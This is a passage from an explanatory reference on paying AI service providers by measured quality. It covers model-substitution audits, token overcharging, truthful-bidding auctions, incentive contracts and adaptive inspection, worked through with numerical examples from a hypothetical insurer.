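| Contradiction tests | That at least one of two answers is wrong | Extra runs and comparisons | The same mistake in every answer |
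| Waiting for the outcome | How accurate a set of forecasts was | Months or years of delay | A wrong explanation behind a right forecast |
| Peer prediction | That evaluators agree more than they would by chance | Payments large enough to reward careful work | A mistake or shortcut that the evaluators share |

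## Paying providers by measured quality

A certificate covers the tested system, but once the insurer signs the contract, the provider decides what to run. Most providers charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces, including hidden reasoning tokens. The insurer sees the answers and the bill, but not which model produced the answers or how much reasoning they needed. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one party can take unobserved actions that cost the other money.

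A provider can exploit this by secretly using a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare company that pays for the most advanced model to summarize medical notes. If the provider sends some of the notes to a weaker model, the company may blame the poor summaries on the randomness of language models.

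A provider can also sell more computation than the job needs or misstate how much it used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus", which a model can produce as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus") or as four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). The customer gets the same word either way, so a provider that charges by the token could report four when the model produced two. Charging by the character would remove the reason to do this, but the price still wouldn't depend on whether the answer was right.

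### Finding out which model answered

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways to detect when a provider has substituted a different model and found that this is hard to do from the answers alone. They suggested that providers release more statistical data about their models' outputs or use secure hardware that can prove which model is running.

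Buyers can check a service more easily when they can compare it with a genuine copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had released. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 services gave a measurably different distribution of answers.

A provider can score differently from the original model without cheating. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, traced many complaints about low benchmark scores to hosts that had set the model's randomness wrongly. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for such legitimate variation. It kept false alarms within the intended limit on all 26 ordinary honest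 services in the study. With a few hundred requests, costing only cents, it could detect a provider that sent 10% of its traffic to another model.

A dishonest provider might recognize a test and use the right model only while it lasts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2026) therefore presents a test whose queries don't follow a noticeable pattern. But the test requires a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computer, so the insurer couldn't use it on a company that keeps its model's weights secret.

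Some resellers of proprietary models appear to cheat on a large scale. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

Honest hosts of the same model can differ widely in price and accuracy. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Prices ranged from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The six services that stored the model's numbers less precisely scored on average 9 points lower on AIME than the full-precision services, and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test. These six services had labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8", which buyers would have to understand to recognize the lower precision.

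*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how well a test could tell two precision levels apart from a model's answers alone. The test scored 1.00 for one model, 0.85 for another and 0.67 for a third, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

Even if the insurer could identify the model every time, it wouldn't know whether the provider had used a sensible amount of computation. Paying for measured quality avoids both problems, because the provider can use any model it likes but earns less if the answers get worse.

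### Two providers and an auction

The two hypothetical providers that diagnose patients from medical records, the example in *Test-Time Compute Games*, can each run their models at low or high effort. Suppose that the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02 and that both providers charge 25% more than their costs:

| Provider and effort | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
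|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| First, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Second, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Second, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

The user's gain is the value of the accuracy minus the price, and welfare is that gain plus the provider's profit. Welfare is highest when the first provider uses its low-effort mode. But the second provider can't offer the user a gain of more than $0.38, so the first can switch to high effort, keep the customer and quadruple its profit. The switch reduces the user's gain by $0.54 while adding only $0.19 to the provider's profit.

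Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that competition leads to this result whenever users always choose the best offer. The strongest provider increases its computation as far as it can while still beating the best offer its rivals could make. Their proposed auction would change this. Each provider chooses a level of effort, estimates its quality on the user's sample queries, and bids that quality and a price. The platform picks the offer with the highest value, defined as quality in dollars minus price. The user then pays the winner's quality in dollars minus the value of the second-best offer.

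The winner's own price doesn't affect what it receives, so it has no reason to ask for more than its cost. In the example, the first provider bids quality worth $1.40 (70 points at $0.02) at a price of $0.25, so its offer is worth $1.15. The second provider's best offer is $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.50. The first provider wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, which leaves a profit of $0.65. With high effort it would receive $1.80 − $0.50 = $1.30 but spend $1.00, for a profit of $0.30.

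The auction raises the total gain from $0.80 to $1.15, but the user gets $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 in the ordinary market. The user always gets the value of the second-best offer, which is low here because the second provider is so weak.

In the paper's simulations, nine small models from the Llama and Qwen families competed to answer school mathematics problems. Each could draw up to 64 answers to a question and submit the one that a scoring model rated highest. Compared with the ordinary market, the auction raised users' gain by 29%, reduced providers' profit by 28%, and raised the sum of the two by 25%. The winning model drew only two answers per question. With three reasoning models, users' gain rose by 2.8%, providers' profit tripled, and the sum rose by 4%.

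These results depend on assumed prices and values. The researchers gave every provider the same 25% margin and chose how much a point of accuracy was worth on each benchmark.

One of the four benchmarks Artola Velasco and colleagues used, TruthfulQA, has open-ended questions about common misconceptions. BLEURT, a model trained to compare texts, scored the answers against true and false reference answers, and each point of this score was worth as much as a point of accuracy on the school mathematics problems. This let them run the market on open-ended questions, but only with reference answers. A refusal letter with the wrong appeal deadline could still resemble a good reference answer, because only one number would differ. They leave open-ended work without reference answers to future research.

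### Paying after a quality check

In the basic auction, a provider could win by exaggerating its quality. An extended version therefore bases the payment on a measurement. The providers bid as before, and the winner then chooses its level of effort and does the work. The platform grades a random sample of the answers and sets

payment = measured quality − value of the second-best offer

With this rule, a provider can't do better than to bid its true quality and cost. To see why, let q(θ) be the dollar value of its average quality at effort θ, c(θ) its cost, q̂ the measured quality and V the value of the best rival offer. If the provider wins, its average profit is

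E[q̂] − V − c(θ) = q(θ) − c(θ) − V

The equality in the proof requires the measurement to be unbiased, meaning that measured quality equals true quality on average at every level of effort.

Now let W be the highest value of q(θ) − c(θ) that the provider can reach, and suppose it bids the quality and cost that go with W. There are two cases:

- **V is greater than W.** The truthful bid loses, and the provider earns nothing. A false bid might win, but the profit would be at most W − V, which is negative.
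- **V is less than W.** The truthful bid wins, and the provider earns W − V by choosing the best level of effort. Any other winning bid earns at most the same, and a losing bid earns nothing.

The provider therefore never gains from a false bid, whatever its rivals do, and the platform doesn't need to know how much effort the provider used.

However, other bids can be just as profitable as the truthful one. The platform chooses the winner by the difference between quality and price, and uses neither number to calculate the payment. The first provider could claim 90% accuracy at a price of $0.65 instead of 70% at $0.25. Both offers are worth $1.15, so the result would be the same. The insurer therefore shouldn't treat a winning bid as a certificate of quality. The measured quality is better evidence if the sample is large enough.

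The proof also assumes that providers care only about average profit. If the platform grades 100 answers from a system that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4.6 percentage points, or about $0.09 in payment. That is over a third of what the first provider spends on the job.

### An honest mistake in a new domain

The proof assumes that the provider knows its own quality. In a new domain it may not, for instance because the insurer's records include more complex cases than the provider's test did. Suppose it expects 80% accuracy, at a cost of $0.25, and the best rival offer is worth $1.10. (This calculation and the one on biased judging below are this reference's own, again at $0.02 a point.) The provider's offer appears to be worth $1.60 − $0.25 = $1.35, so it wins. But it gets only 60% of the answers right:

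| | Without a quality check | With a quality check |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1.60 − $1.10 = $0.50 | $1.20 − $1.10 = $0.10 |
| Provider's profit | $0.25 | −$0.15 |
| User's gain | $1.20 − $0.50 = $0.70 | $1.20 − $0.10 = $1.10 |

With the check, the user gets the same $1.10 as if the provider had estimated its own quality correctly. The provider pays for its own mistake, so it has a good reason to test on local records before bidding. The winner of an auction with many bidders is also likely to have overestimated its quality, just as the best of ten test scores tends to be too high.

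The user's $1.10 does not correct the answers, though, and only 60% of them are right. If a wrong diagnosis code leads the insurer to refuse a valid claim, two cents a point may be far too little compensation. The insurer can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum accuracy, whatever the discount.

If accuracy had fallen below 55%, the payment would have been negative, and the provider would have had to pay the user. Many contracts don't allow this, but setting the minimum payment at zero can make exaggeration profitable. Suppose a weak provider is right half the time and spends $0.02 on the job. An honest offer would be worth $0.98 and lose to the rival's $1.10. If the provider exaggerates and wins, and the platform checks only 20 answers, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least 12 will be right and the provider will be paid. Otherwise it receives nothing. Its average payment is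 just under $0.05, more than twice its cost. Without the minimum, the average payment would be −$0.10.

*LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a proposed market for models that sellers have trained to write in a particular style. A seller receives a fixed price plus or minus an adjustment, which depends on how well its description of the style matches the platform's measurement. A floor on the adjustment protects honest sellers from unlucky measurements. But a seller does best by being honest only if a false description would lose it more in adjustments than it would gain from extra customers.

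### A biased judge

If an AI judge measures the quality and its errors depend on the level of effort, the auction can encourage the wrong level. Take the first provider again, with the rival offer worth $0.50. Suppose the judge likes long explanations, so it scores the low-effort answers 55 instead of 70 and the high-effort answers 95 instead of 90:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | $1.40 | $1.80 |
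| Measured quality | $1.10 | $1.90 |
| Payment | $0.60 | $1.40 |
| Cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Provider's profit | $0.35 | $0.40 |
| User's true gain | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Total gain | $1.15 | $0.80 |

High effort is now more profitable, so the provider chooses it, and welfare falls from $1.15 to $0.80, the same as in the ordinary market. The user gains $0.40, less than the rival's offer, but wouldn't notice because the gain looks like $0.50 when judged by measured quality.

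The extra effort costs $0.75, so it pays whenever the judge scores high-effort answers more than 37.5 points above low-effort ones. The judge scores them 40 points higher, so the effort pays, although the true difference is only 20 points. A judge that added five points to every provider's score at every level of effort would do no harm once all the providers allowed for it in their bids, because the added points would also raise the second-best offer and so cancel out of the payment.

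Human verdicts could correct the judge's average, but only if they covered the answers the winner delivered, because the correction depends on effort. It would be +15 points for low effort and −5 for high effort. The insurer's three specialists would give the verdicts on its letters, and a provider could learn to write what they like.

### Contracts that reward good results

An insurer that negotiates with only one provider can't hold an auction, but it can tie the payment to quality. Saig and colleagues proposed such contracts for text generation in 2024, drawing on economists' work on moral hazard. The buyer announces how much it will pay for each possible score, and the provider then chooses a model. Payments can't be negative, so the buyer has to make a strong model profitable through rewards alone.

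Suppose a provider has a strong model that codes 90% of the insurer's records correctly and costs $0.01 per record, and a weak one that codes 80% correctly and costs almost nothing (invented figures). If the insurer pays t for each right code, the provider will choose the strong model when

0.90t − $0.01 ≥ 0.80t

so t has to be at least $0.10. The insurer would then pay an average of $0.09 per record for a model that costs a penny to run. If the weak model were right 85% of the time, t would have to be $0.20, because a right code would be weaker evidence that the provider had used the strong one.

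The same thing happened in the researchers' experiments with three sizes of Meta's CodeLlama model. The contract for an easy set of programming problems cost more than the one for a harder set, because the models' pass rates were closer together on the easy set.

The insurer can pay much less if it judges many records together. Suppose the provider codes 100,000 records a month, which costs $1,000 with the strong model, and the senior coders check 100 of them at random. The insurer pays a lump sum if at least 90 are right and nothing otherwise. The strong model passes this test 58.3% of the time and the weak one 0.6%, so the lump sum has to be at least

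$1,000/(0.583 − 0.006) ≈ $1,730

On average, the insurer pays about $1,010 a month, compared with $9,000 if it paid $0.10 per correct code. But an honest provider receives nothing in five months out of twelve, which a small company might not survive. Saig and colleagues warn that contracts with the lowest average payment can deter providers that dislike risk.

With a gentler pass mark of 86, the strong model would pass 93% of the time, and a payment of about $1,180 would make it as profitable as the weak one. But the provider could then send a fifth of the records to the weak model. It would save $200 and still pass about 78% of the time, earning about $30 a month more than if it used the strong model throughout. The insurer would be paying for a substitution that the contract was supposed to prevent. With a pass mark of 90, mixing the models this way would not increase the provider's profit.

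Designing such a contract is closely related to designing a statistical test of whether the provider used the strong model. The test can err by passing the weak model or failing the strong one. Saig and colleagues prove that the contract with the lowest maximum payment uses the test with the smallest sum of these two error rates. The contract with the lowest average payment uses the test that minimizes the ratio of the weak model's chance of passing to the strong model's. Noisier grading makes the models harder to tell apart, so the buyer has to pay more.

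The buyer doesn't need to know the provider's exact costs, only an upper limit on how much those costs differ. In an experiment with three Llama 2 models and GPT-4 as the judge, not knowing the exact costs raised the lowest possible average payment by 15%. It raised the lowest possible maximum payment from $6.16 to $6.63 per million tokens, or nearly 8%, although the paper gives the increase as 1.7%. Two of the three kinds of contract paid nothing for a poor answer, a basic amount for an average one and extra for an excellent one.

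The buyer needs to know how often each model gets each score. An insurer with a new kind of record would first have to test both models on such records. Otherwise, it might set the reward too low and get the weak model.

### Paying for a closer look only when it helps

Grading answers carefully can cost more than the answers themselves. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts under which the buyer runs a cheap check first and pays for an expensive one only if the first gives certain results. The contract specifies in advance which results lead to the expensive check and how much the provider receives in each case.

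They tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with comparisons between models' answers and those of GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answer. The researchers assumed that an answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the buyer.

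Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. The buyer inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for each one that won. This made GPT-4o the most profitable choice for the provider and left the buyer with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that treated all answers alike.

Length was a useful signal here partly because GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. The simulated provider could choose only among the three models, but a real provider might also tell the cheap model to keep its answers short, which would require recalculating the contract.

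A second experiment used results from SWE-bench, with two software tests as the cheap check and eight more as the expensive one. When tests were cheap, it was best to run the extra eight after the code passed both of the first two. When tests cost more, it was better to run the extra eight only after the code failed both, and when tests were very expensive, not to run them at all. When the number of tests could also be chosen, the cheapest contract used three at first and 17 more if needed.

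Sometimes inspection isn't worth buying. In one of the paper's examples, good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the provider $1, but the buyer can't recognize it without an inspection that also costs $1. The buyer would have to spend $2 to get work worth $2, so no contract leaves it better off.

Saig and colleagues consider contracts in which a random inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. Without that restriction, a buyer could in theory bring the cost of inspection close to zero by inspecting almost never and promising an enormous reward when an inspection finds good work. They exclude such contracts because no real buyer could afford the reward and few providers would accept the gamble.

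This would suit the insurer's letters. A program could check every letter for the claim number and the appeal deadline, and specialists could read a random tenth of those that pass. The provider would receive the full fee for an unread letter and less for one in which a specialist finds a mistake. The reduction would have to be large enough to make up for the 90% chance that a letter that passes goes unread.

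### Collusion and the lack of real markets

The auction works only if the providers compete. In the two-provider example, the second provider could agree not to bid in return for a share of the profit. The second-best offer would then be worth nothing, and the user would pay $1.40, the full value of the first provider's work. The first provider's profit would rise from $0.65 to $1.15, so the two would have an extra $0.50 to divide. Measuring quality doesn't prevent this, since the work is as good as promised. The insurer could protect itself by entering its own coders as a bidder, so the second-best offer is never worth less than doing the work in-house.

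Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the danger of collusion and call for tests with real market data. Their results come from simulations, and both contract studies used benchmark results with estimated or assumed costs. In a real market, providers could also learn how the platform grades, bid low at first to drive out rivals, or refuse to take part.

An insurer could first try paying for quality on a small part of an ordinary contract. It might pay 90% of the usual fee for every record and make the rest depend on how its own coders grade a monthly random sample. With so little money at stake, the provider may still profit from using a cheaper model, but the insurer would learn how much the scores vary before relying on them for the whole bill.
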